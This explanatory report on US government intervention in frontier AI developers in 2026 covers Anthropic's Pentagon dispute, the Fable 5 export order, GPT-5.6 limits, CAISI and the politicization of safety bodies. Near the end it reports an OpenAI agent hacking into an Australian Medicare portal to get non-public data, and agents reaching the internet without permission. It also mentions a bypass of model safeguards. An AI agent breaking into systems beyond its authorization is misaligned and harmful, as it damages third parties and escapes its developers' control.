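On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On November 18, the administration opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit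 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other agencies from buying Anthropic's products or defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. The military has found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that, after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using them for "war activities".

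The majority's position is reasonable for a customer deciding what goes into its own weapons, who needs a tool that works and doesn't have to prove that its maker is malicious. But trained refusals are much of what a safety unit produces, and under this ruling the government can treat a safeguard as a security risk because officials dislike it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the statute could now reach other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with an agency's wishes. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that this would discourage developers from setting limits at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

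The Pentagon did not get the change it wanted from Anthropic. The company gave up most of its restrictions through ordinary bargaining but kept the last two when threatened, although it estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Under the principal-agent test, the penalty was heavy and the government was certain to notice defiance, but Anthropic valued its limits more than avoiding the penalty. It told the court that giving them up would defeat the purpose for which its founders created the company. A threat of lost sales works less well on a company that believes its identity is at stake, at least while it has other customers.

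### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department acted much faster in June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that limit its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It had also offered a smaller group Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to stop giving any foreign national access to either model.

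Export controls can cover a foreigner's access inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. The directive applied to foreign nationals in the country, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, within about seven hours. A customer's software may send requests to a model on behalf of many users, so checking nationality would have meant identifying the users behind every such connection. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

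Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said officials had told it that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of the underlying model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If the bypass was broad, the government had good reason to act quickly, because a method that works for one person can spread to thousands within a day.

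Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and unlocked those abilities in only one instance. It believed the same method would unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

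Outside observers disagreed about the reasons for the intervention. Kahn reports that some saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company, which had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. He thought a government would eventually take such a description literally.

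Export law was a poor fit for the danger officials described. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and the order as written left Americans with full access. It protected against both only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. The order also risked slowing the repair, since any foreign researchers on Anthropic's safety staff had lost permission to use the model they would need to test. In the order's defense, foreign intelligence services were probably the government's greatest worry, and officials could use export law the same afternoon.

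Anthropic negotiated with the administration, added safeguards and restored access on July 1, after 19 days. This is the clearest case in 2026 of the federal government changing a developer's safety work. Officials withheld something the company needed until it dealt with a particular weakness, much as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. But Boeing's engineers could look up the rules their aircraft had to meet, while the letter in Anthropic's case lacked details. Anthropic's staff had to learn what to repair, and how well the repair must work, from the officials they were negotiating with.

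### The limits on GPT-5.6

Within two weeks of the Fable 5 shutdown, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold back a full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on an unnamed source, reported that only a small set of government-approved partners would get the model at first. According to the article, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

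The source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the source, Lutnick wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but that OpenAI would cooperate while it worked toward a more sustainable approach.

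The administration then approved access customer by customer. The arrangement ended in July, and the White House has denied that OpenAI needed its clearance to launch.

That denial is probably legally correct, because the offices had only made a request. It is less convincing as a description of OpenAI's position. Lutnick's department had just issued an order that forced a competitor to withdraw two models in an evening, and an executive who had watched that happen might treat a request as an instruction. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI may also have agreed that a gradual launch was prudent.

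Approving customers is also different from directing a safety unit. An official who allows a bank, but not a small software company, to use GPT-5.6 is judging the buyers. That can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals for a few weeks while defenders fix their software, but the official isn't deciding which experiments OpenAI's testers run or which safeguards its engineers strengthen.

The request is some evidence that the Fable 5 order was not simply revenge. OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was cut off, yet the administration still restricted OpenAI's model once it became comparably capable. The administration did treat the two companies unequally, since it held a discussion with OpenAI before launch but issued an order to Anthropic after launch. Timing may explain part of that difference, because officials learned of the bypass when Fable 5 was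 already in public use.

### The June executive order and CAISI

Trump had signed an executive order on AI security earlier in June, directing several agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to new models for testing. Axios reported that the order was delayed because officials argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the system should be. When the GPT-5.6 request came, the administration was still building the system, and OpenAI had no set rules to follow.

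The government already had a body that could do such tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. Its staff look mainly for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and can tell a developer about weaknesses in time to fix them. CAISI relies on developers' agreement and cannot itself forbid a launch.

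The Secretary of Commerce oversees both CAISI and the officials who administer export controls. If a developer voluntarily gives CAISI a model to test and the result is bad, another part of the same department could issue a compulsory order. Executives therefore have more reason to take CAISI's findings seriously than they would those of a purely advisory body. A cautious company also has a reason to give testers less time or a narrower version of the model.

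Early access would improve on what happened in June if the government said beforehand how it would use the test results. For example, CAISI could tell a company that it will run a fixed set of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and that the government will ask for a delay only if more than a stated share succeed. The company's safety unit could then run similar attempts months before the launch. Without such a threshold, the developer would learn little from early access about what the government wants, though the government would learn more about the model.

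### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, five days after the White House Accord, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He called it the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

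The force has 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the group will review how companies report hacks and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that the force would leave risk management mainly to the companies.

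If the report stays within that charter, officials will still have to rely on laws written for foreign sabotage and exports to stop the next dangerous model. Even without new legislation, the force could help by stating which office speaks for the government, since OpenAI dealt with two White House offices and a cabinet secretary over a single launch. It could also publish the conditions under which officials would use export controls again.

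The choice of leaders suggests a focus on security. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Michael wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that US intelligence agencies have also sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. They know more than a standards agency about how foreign spies might use a model, but they would probably classify more of their methods and results, leaving a developer's safety staff less to learn from.

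Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29. The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It sets no standard for testing or releasing a model.

### Fast discretion or published rules

The strongest reason for leaving such decisions to officials' judgment is speed. A rule that takes a year to write can't deal with a bypass that someone discovered on Friday morning. Officials may also be relying on intelligence they can't reveal, and a detailed public explanation of a bypass would teach people to use it. Written thresholds also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had no written safeguards for its own highest danger level when GPT-6 Astra reached it, and a federal agency would probably find it harder to keep such a document current.

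Published rules help a safety unit because they reach it before the launch. A tester who knows that regulators will check for a certain weakness can ask for the time and computing power to look for it, and has a better argument against an executive who wants to skip the work. Anthropic's safety staff could not have used the government's standard this way in June, because they learned of the government's objection when the order arrived.

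Unpredictable enforcement also weakens the incentive to be careful. If a developer thinks a model with sound safeguards is as likely to attract an order as one with weak safeguards, the risk of wrongful suspicion cancels the whole deterrent in the principal-agent test. Even enormous penalties would then give no one a reason to improve their safeguards. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 had the same weakness matters here because, if true, the weakness alone can't explain why the government restricted one model and not the other.

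The order could also make developers less candid. Governments and the public need developers to say when a model is dangerous, though Girnus may be right that Anthropic invited the order by describing Mythos that way. If frank safety reports lead to export controls and vague ones don't, company lawyers will ask for vaguer reports. Safety staff would then find it harder to warn the officials who are supposed to protect the public.

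A law could keep most of the speed while requiring a standard. Officials could halt access to a model immediately, but the order would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless they gave the company written reasons, in confidence if necessary. They would have to name the test that a repaired model must pass, and CAISI could run it. The company would have a right to reply and to show that rival models fail the same test. Anthropic has asked for something similar in principle. Developers might learn to pass the named test while leaving related weaknesses unfixed, so CAISI would need to vary it.

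Legal procedures restrain officials only if someone enforces them in time. The law behind the first Pentagon designation required Hegseth to consult his officials, consider milder measures and explain himself in writing. He announced the result before taking these steps, and the government later conceded that it had made procedural errors. Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a federal court. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a lawsuit that was filed on the first morning and moved equally fast might have restored access only a day or two sooner.

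## What does political direction cost a security or safety body?

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 rested on a judgment that someone had found a dangerous way around the model's safeguards. Politicians usually leave such judgments to specialists in a security or safety body whose budget they control and whose leaders they often choose. Political direction means elected leaders or their appointees instructing that body, and most of it is a normal part of government. It becomes politicization when it skews the body's findings or choice of targets to suit those in power.

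Political direction can distort what a body finds, send it after the wrong people, drive out its experts and lead outsiders to stop believing it. Most of the good evidence on these harms comes from intelligence agencies and the US civil service.

### Distorted findings

The political scientist Joshua Rovner, whose book *Fixing the Facts* covers the problem, traces distorted findings to domestic politics. A leader who adopts a controversial policy has to win over skeptics at home, and intelligence helps because people tend to overrate secret information. Rovner explains in *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* that if the leader has publicly committed to the policy and the intelligence doesn't support it, he may press officials to change the intelligence. A leader who hasn't yet committed can more easily listen to findings that contradict the policy.

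The book's cases include the Nixon and Ford administrations' treatment of intelligence estimates on the Soviet Union, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. In 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, was telling Congress that the Soviets wanted the ability to destroy US missiles in a first strike. A draft intelligence estimate called this highly unlikely. Richard Helms, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), deleted the passage after one of Laird's aides raised the political objection that it contradicted Laird's public position.

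The best-known dispute concerns Iraq. In October 2002 US agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

Official inquiries into the errors about Iraq's weapons mostly blamed poor intelligence and analysis. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in 2005, after analysts who had worked on the issue denied that pressure had altered their conclusions. But the commission also described an environment that did not encourage skepticism. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, though it concluded that the government's public dossier had relied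 on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

Three Democrats on the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, thought their colleagues had ignored the fact that senior officials had announced their conclusions about Iraq before asking the agencies for theirs. The senators cited the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who had told the committee that the administration's questioning on Iraq was harsher than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

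Rovner (2012) goes further than the three senators. He attributes the false estimates to a complete collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers, and argues that pressure before the war changed how the agencies treated worst-case scenarios. According to the book's description at Schweitzer Online, he considers the American and British inquiries "fundamentally wrong" about what had happened.

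The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as pressure. The analysts' denials are good evidence that nobody ordered them to reach a false conclusion, but weaker evidence that the atmosphere didn't affect them, because an analyst who dropped a caveat to avoid another round of hostile questions may not think of it as giving in. Intelligence services in France and Germany also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, even though their governments opposed the war, so pressure probably didn't create the belief. But it may well have made the US agencies sound more certain than they should have been.

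Officials can also distort a finding without being told to. In *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, Rovner warns of "soft politicization", in which intelligence officials play down bad news to keep their access to policymakers. An inquiry that looks for improper orders would probably miss this.

### Misdirected targets

A body that reports everything truthfully can still investigate the wrong people. In 1975 the US Senate created a committee under Senator Frank Church to examine the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that the headquarters of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters over two decades, and the Internal Revenue Service had begun tax investigations for political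 reasons.

The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let agencies handle political intelligence, and that some had encouraged it. Lyndon Johnson's White House asked the FBI to compare what senators said about the Vietnam War with the Communist Party's position. Shortly before the 1964 election, it also asked the FBI to search its files on everyone in the Senate office of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater.

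FBI officials sometimes doubted that political requests were proper but carried them out anyway. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* recounts a case from 1968, when a White House aide wanted telephone records showing whom Spiro Agnew, the Republican candidate for vice president, or his running mate Nixon had called from Albuquerque. Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, refused to contact the telephone company so late in the evening. President Johnson then got on the phone and reminded him who was commander in chief. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told DeLoach to keep refusing, but ordered the check the next day.

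Leak inquiries gave officials a convenient justification for surveillance. The Nixon administration authorized 17 wiretaps, supposedly to find the source of national security leaks. For three of the people wiretapped, the committee found no record of any national security claim. Two of the three were domestic policy advisers with no access to foreign policy documents.

This surveillance also took up effort that the agencies could have spent on real threats. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI conducted over 500,000 investigations of people and groups it considered potentially subversive. The investigations rested mainly on laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government, but prosecutors had brought no case under those laws since 1957.

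Some critics dismissed the inquiry as a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, according to the U.S. Senate's own history. Church did run in 1976, but many of the committee's findings rest on the agencies' memos and on testimony from their officials, so those findings don't depend on his motives. It is harder to tell how much of the surveillance politicians caused, because agencies started some of it themselves and hid it from the officials who were supposed to supervise them.

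### Lost expertise

Presidents often try to make an agency responsive by putting their own people in charge. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) measured how well those people managed. George W. Bush's budget office had graded federal programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the total. Lewis matched 614 graded programs to the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them and compared political appointees with career officials.

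| Type of bureau chief | Average grade | Average months in the job | Had worked in the bureau before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career manager | 69.6 | 38 | 71% |
| Appointee confirmed by the Senate | 63.5 | 20 | 25% |
| Appointee in the senior civil service | 58.7 | 17 | 37% |

Appointees tend to run larger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After adjusting for that and other differences, Lewis estimated that appointees' programs scored 5 to 6 points lower. This is a modest gap, equivalent to a weak program falling from the 10th percentile to the 5th. Prior experience in the bureau raised scores by about 5 points, and another ten months in the job added 2 to 2.5. Appointees had slightly more education and much more business experience, but neither made a measurable difference.

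An obvious weakness of the grades is that the White House's own budget office helped produce them. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, so officials' opinions of a policy may have affected its grade. Lewis argues that any such bias would probably have favored the administration's appointees, and that the true gap may be larger than he measured. However, presidents don't choose at random which bureaus get appointees. When Lewis used the budget office's broad ratings, such as "effective" or "adequate", he could no longer establish a difference after controlling for other factors. The grades also measure management, so they can't show whether an appointee distorted a finding.

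In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis later studied 1,016 programs and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career executives. They also concluded that such appointments give presidents political capital and arguably improve accountability, as quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential Patronage Makes for Bad Managers* (2013).

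Politicians can also strip a body of expertise by cutting its staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads US civilian cyber defense, lost more than 1,000 people during Trump's second term, about a third of its workforce (Matishak and Smalley, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*). Republicans had complained for years that the agency's work against election disinformation singled out conservatives. An elected government may end work it considers improper, but a cut of that size almost certainly removed many people who didn't work on disinformation. The agency still scanned election systems for weaknesses before the November 2026 midterms, though it stayed largely in the background.

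### Lost belief

Outsiders usually can't check a secret finding, so they judge it by whether they trust the people who produced it. One abuse of that trust can make them doubt later findings, even sound ones. In August 2013 British intelligence judged it highly likely that Syria's government had carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. He acknowledged during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272.

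Many members had other reasons to vote no, including fear of another long war, so the result doesn't measure how many disbelieved the assessment. But Cameron thought the earlier episode had made his case harder to win, even though it had happened ten years before, under a different governing party. Lewis measured the effect of political direction on management, but no comparable study has measured this loss of trust.

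Leaders add to the problem when they use a body's findings to sell a policy. Rovner's example was the Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration defended partly by citing US intelligence. If the agencies later discovered that Iran was cheating, an administration that had staked its reputation on the deal might not want to hear it. The agencies would also face pressure to report publicly on a subject where every statement helped one political side.

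### The case for political control

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence has to engage with policy to be useful. Analysts who keep their distance from policymakers protect their objectivity, but they may answer questions policymakers aren't asking, or answer them after the decision. Working more closely with policymakers exposes analysts to pressure. Betts thought some of this risk came with the job, and that officials would ignore analysts who avoided it entirely.

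Joseph Nye, who once chaired the council that writes US intelligence estimates, gave a related reason in a passage quoted in AEI's *The Politicization of Intelligence Part 2*. Facts about the most important questions are rarely conclusive, and leaders often can't wait for better ones. Analysts therefore have to interpret the evidence and judge how likely each outcome is, and they can do this better if they know what the leader is deciding. For example, if a laboratory finds that a model can break into half of the laboratory's practice networks, it should write one report for an official deciding whether to delay the launch and a different report for an official deciding which power companies to warn.

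Political direction also has a democratic justification, since voters can remove a president but not a laboratory director, and a body that chooses its own mission answers to nobody they elected. Lewis's results give appointees some support on this point. Bureau chiefs who had worked in the White House or Congress scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on the part of the grade covering a program's purpose and design. They seem to have been better at turning what politicians wanted into a clear program, though no better at running it.

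Hoover's FBI shows what can happen when elected leaders can't restrain a security body. He ran the Bureau from 1924 until his death in 1972. The Church Committee found that the FBI collected information without effective restraints and offered some of it to presidents unasked, apparently to win favor. This practice strengthened the Bureau whichever party was in power. Members of Congress believed, correctly, that it held damaging information about politicians, and House majority leader Hale Boggs spoke of their "fear" of it. People who fear an agency are unlikely to cut its budget or question its director closely.

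The Bureau also acted on its own political views. Its officials set out to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation as a civil rights leader. They mailed him a recording made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

Even a direct decision by the president did not always stop an illegal program. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the CIA signed a document in which they told President Nixon that opening private mail was illegal and had ended, and proposed resuming it, though the CIA had never stopped. Nixon approved the proposal and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters. More independence for the agency would have made the program even harder for a president to stop.

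### Setting priorities without dictating results

Elected leaders need to control a body's general priorities, but the damage in these cases came mostly from control over its findings or its individual targets. A president can properly tell the FBI to spend more on foreign spies and less on bank robbery. He shouldn't tell it that a senator is a foreign agent or which senator to investigate. Similarly, a government can tell an AI testing body to concentrate on biological weapons, while the body's scientists decide what the tests found and the same written standard determines which models they test.

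This line can be hard to apply because the choice of question often affects the answer. Johnson had already decided that Communists were behind much of the protest against the Vietnam War. The FBI misled readers of its reports without having to invent anything, by emphasizing Communist efforts to influence the protests and playing down the fact that the vast majority of demonstrators were not under Communist control.

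A useful test of an instruction is whether it would still make sense if the leader had no preference about the result. "Find out how much this model helps someone make a pathogen" passes this test, but "Find the evidence that this company's model is dangerous" doesn't. Putting instructions in writing also helps, because later investigators can read them. Johnson's staff understood this, and an aide once told DeLoach that the president wanted no record of a request, but DeLoach made one anyway.

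After the Church Committee, Congress moved toward such a division by limiting FBI directors to a single ten-year term in 1976 and, in 1978, requiring a special court to approve most wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. A ten-year term allows a director to outlast the president who chose him while preventing another 48-year tenure. Lewis found that programs run by chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. Only about 7 percent of the programs had such chiefs, and those programs may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that leaders can set a body's goals without being able to dismiss its head at will.

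### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The law provides for five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

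Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and told it to reorganize and cut staff, while allowing growth in some areas such as reactor licensing. Those are largely choices for elected leaders. Not building reactors also has drawbacks, and Congress had already passed a law in 2024, with support from both parties, telling the NRC to work more efficiently.

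Another part of the order comes closer to dictating a finding. The NRC has long assumed that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. In the order, the president told the commission to reconsider that assumption and also called it flawed. Scientists disagree about the effects of very low doses, so a review is reasonable. But staff who conduct one after the president has announced the answer are in the position Rovner describes. Outsiders will also have trouble telling whether a new limit reflects the evidence or the order.

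In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had removed him without cause, contrary to the law and long-standing precedent. The White House replied that organizations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals, and that the president may remove officials who exercise his executive authority. That view of the president's powers is coherent, but acting on it leaves the remaining commissioners less secure. A commissioner who doubts a reactor's design now has to consider whether she could be fired for voting against it.

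The agency also appears to have lost some expertise. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that almost 200 people had left since January. Some would have left anyway, and we can't tell from the figure how many were experienced reactor specialists. Distorted safety findings are harder to establish. A commission that approves reactors faster may be cutting waste or missing dangers, and the difference might not appear until the reactors have run for years.

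### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

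The institute is part of a government department and has no commissioners with protected terms, so ministers were entitled to make this change. They altered the institute's priorities openly and left its scientists free to report what they found. The scientists have kept publishing, and in December 2025 they released a long report on trends in what models can do. The institute also got a new interim director in 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

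With the narrower mandate, people worried about biased AI systems lost a public body that might have examined those systems. Critics also fear that a body with closer links to the security services will keep more of its work secret. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is evidence that ministers have distorted a finding.

### CAISI

The Trump administration made a similar change in 2025, when it dropped "Safety" from the name of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center now aims to measure "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Like the British change, the American one mostly concerns priorities.

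The turnover at the top has been more damaging. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Collin Burns, who became director in 2026, lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he left at the administration's request after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in court against the government, and a director from the company would have had a real conflict of interest in testing its models, but he could have recused himself from those tests. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so a rule against such ties would exclude much of the expertise.

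Chris Fall, a scientist who had held senior posts at the Energy Department, took over the center in April. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reports that the Commerce Department said he brought the scientific leadership the job needed. It also cites a Politico report that he was behind talks in June with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He had the technical knowledge for that role, but a director who negotiates for the government will find it harder to present his center's test results as neutral.

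Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, though an official said the department had always understood his appointment as interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency that contains CAISI, became acting director as well. If the official is right, Fall's departure wasn't a political purge, but it still left CAISI without a leader who could expect to stay. Lewis's results suggest that managers need years to learn a bureau well.

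CAISI also seems to have lost influence within the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. The center had published assessments of Chinese models but had revealed little about its evaluation methods. It may have published mainly on Chinese models because anyone can download them, while US developers share unreleased models in confidence. But readers who see only the results for foreign competitors can't tell whether CAISI holds American models to the same standard.

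ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent leader, and had its staff reporting to the White House. White House officials may want test results quickly after a summer of emergencies, and Betts recommends that kind of engagement. The arrangement also gives them a chance to influence or suppress the results, and either is harder to detect when CAISI doesn't publish its research.

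The turnover, the loss of a director over his past employer and the silence are therefore documented, but interference with a test is so far only feared. Outsiders could trust CAISI less even if no one ever changes a result, because a developer that receives a bad result will have grounds to ask whether the White House wanted it, and the public can ask the same about a good one.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of the standards agency. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center, but Hanson's removal shows that a statute may not protect the people who run it. A legal duty to send CAISI's full results to Congress on a fixed schedule, and a summary to the public, would help more directly. A president could still replace the director but would find it harder to hide what the staff had already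 found.

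## Can developers and governments trust each other's restraint?

Doubts about CAISI also affect what developers will tell it. If a company suspects that officials want a particular test result, it has a reason to withhold information. Officials who notice this then have reason to suspect the company.

Governments mainly fear that a developer will hide something dangerous. Officials can't ask about an incident they don't know happened. OpenAI staff, for example, saw agents reaching the internet without permission about two months before the public heard of it.

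Developers fear that officials will use disclosures arbitrarily or to retaliate. The order against Fable 5 and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gave them grounds for both fears. Developers also worry that secrets they share with a government will reach a competitor.

### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has broken into another company's network, and nobody outside knows. If the developer reports this, there is a chance r that the government responds with a reprisal, such as an order to withdraw a product, which costs the company R. If it says nothing, there is a chance d that someone discovers the concealment, which costs it D. A developer that cares only about its own costs will report the incident when

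r × R < d × D

The right side is the expected penalty for hiding something, much as in the principal-agent test. The left side depends on how the government treats companies that come forward. The table uses invented numbers, with R and D both set to 100.

| Situation | r | d | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable officials, few audits | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | Conceals |
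| Predictable rules, few audits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | Reports |
| Unpredictable officials, more audits | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | Reports |
| More audits, but officials punish more of what they learn | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | Conceals |

Audits raise d, and predictable rules lower r. Either can change the developer's decision, but a government that expands audits while punishing more of the companies that report may see no less concealment. Raising the penalty for concealment also discourages it, if the penalty for a reported incident stays lower. If both penalties double, the decision in every row stays the same.

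The model leaves out costs of reporting that arise even when the government does nothing, such as angry customers and lawsuits from victims. If those come to 15, the total cost of reporting in the second row rises from 10 to 25, and the developer conceals instead. The model also leaves out reasons to report that are unrelated to penalties. Managers may want to help the victim fix the security flaw, or may expect their own staff to object if they stay silent.

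Besides fully reporting an incident or hiding it, a company can report late, leave out the worst details, or write to an office that is unlikely to react. A company can only report what it has found, so heavy penalties for hiding a known incident give managers a reason not to search for incidents. Auditors should therefore also check how hard the company looked.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

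OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. When that failed, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

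OpenAI's security team began reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack and had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days later. The email went to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and staff found it about 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

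OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Both explanations are plausible, since the agent's behavior was unfamiliar and engineers normally report software flaws to other engineers. But the portal stayed online with the flaw until September 15, so the delay left Services Australia exposed for more than a month after OpenAI knew. A five-day deadline like the EU Code's would have required a first report by August 17 if the breach counted as serious.

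The disclosure model doesn't explain the case well. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so d was low. A purely self-interested company would have stayed silent unless it expected almost no reprisal. OpenAI may have felt obliged to tell the victim. It may also have thought secrecy impractical, because it has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and one omission could have come out later. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish these motives.

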